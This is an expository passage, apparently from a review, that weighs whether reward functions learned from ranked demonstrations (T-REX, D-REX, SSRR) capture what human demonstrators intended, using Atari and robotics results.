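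Researchers also remove some misleading inputs before training. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network so that it could not just learn to read the score. This is a sensible precaution against an obvious shortcut, but the problem with the signed distance in the feeding task was harder to foresee, and removing that input would have removed the information the reward needed.

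### What would count as ground truth for a person

When the demonstrator is a person, researchers have no true reward function to compare with the learned one, and they cannot determine it from behaviour alone. The simplest substitute is to give the demonstrator a goal. The table-tennis test of SSRR came close to this. The researchers provided the demonstrations themselves and specified what a good topspin stroke requires, so they could measure success without using the learned reward.

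The SSRR policy scored 86.3 on the SSRR reward, against 61.8 for the demonstrations, but this adds little evidence that the reward matches the demonstrator's intent. Training a policy to maximise a reward should raise its score on that reward whether or not the reward is right. The AIRL policy's strokes scored 73.7 on the same reward, well above the demonstrations, although that policy returned the ball more slowly and usually failed.

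Assigned goals make good tests, but they leave out the cases where inverse optimal control is most useful because people cannot write down what they want. There, researchers could show demonstrators the learned behaviour beside their own and ask which is closer to what they meant. This would test the policy more than the learned cost. A person might also approve of a result they had not intended, such as an exploit in a game, or reject a faster motion because it looks dangerous.

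Questions about situations where candidate rewards disagree would be more informative. Someone who has only compared large red boxes with small blue ones could choose between a small red box and a large blue one. For the feeding robot, the researchers could ask people to compare a spoon that stops at the mouth with one that continues behind the head. Predicting such choices would test the learned reward in a way that ordinary held-out comparisons do not. But it is hard to know which situations to ask about, since Tien and colleagues discovered the signed-distance error only after training a policy and examining the reward.

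The existing human evidence doesn't establish that the learned cost matches the demonstrator's intent. When T-REX learned from recordings of novice Atari players, it scored 6,869 on Q*bert against 875 for the best player, and 20,000 on Video Pinball against 4,210. But it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best player had 2,600, and less than half the best player's score on Ms Pacman. Brown and colleagues point out that both games require navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. They used the game's score both to rank the players' runs and to judge the result, so the test is more about the score than about what each player was trying to do.

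In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight raters gave their own judgements of simulated robots, but the study again used the benchmark's reward to measure how well the policies performed. None of the papers on the human experiments described here reports asking people whether the trained policy did what they had wanted.

### The case that rankings do reveal intent

Rankings still carry information about the goal. On Enduro and Seaquest, agents rewarded only for survival scored 0 and 1, because a player can stay alive without doing anything useful. D-REX scored 248 and 801, beating the best demonstration on both games. A survival bonus cannot explain those scores, although the added recordings of an idle player gave D-REX some help.

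The learned rewards also reflected details that nobody had labelled. Among the Seaquest frames that Brown and colleagues examined, D-REX's reward was lowest just before a shark hit the player's submarine, although the only labels were for the amount of noise in whole runs. On Space Invaders, the frame with the highest T-REX reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact. No demonstration had achieved this, so a reward that merely justified the demonstrations would not be expected to rate that frame highest.

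The failures found by Tien and colleagues also fit this view. Their learned rewards could distinguish feeding from spilling, and touching a target from flailing. Removing the irrelevant inputs on Reacher produced a far better policy from much the same comparisons. The rankings contained useful information about the goal, but they did not determine how the network should combine its inputs in situations the runs did not cover.

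Results on HalfCheetah suggest that this information is likely to be enough when the true reward is simple and there are many pairs. With 780 pairs, Tien and colleagues found the usual pattern, in which the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the expert, even though the expert's true return was twice as high. With 7,140 pairs, the two scored about equally. With 52,326, the expert scored 816 and the trained policy 191, so the policy's poor true return came from a failure of reinforcement learning, not from the reward. They attribute the improvement to the simplicity of the task's true reward, which is almost entirely forward velocity. The best evidence that T-REX and D-REX can extrapolate in continuous control comes from the same task.
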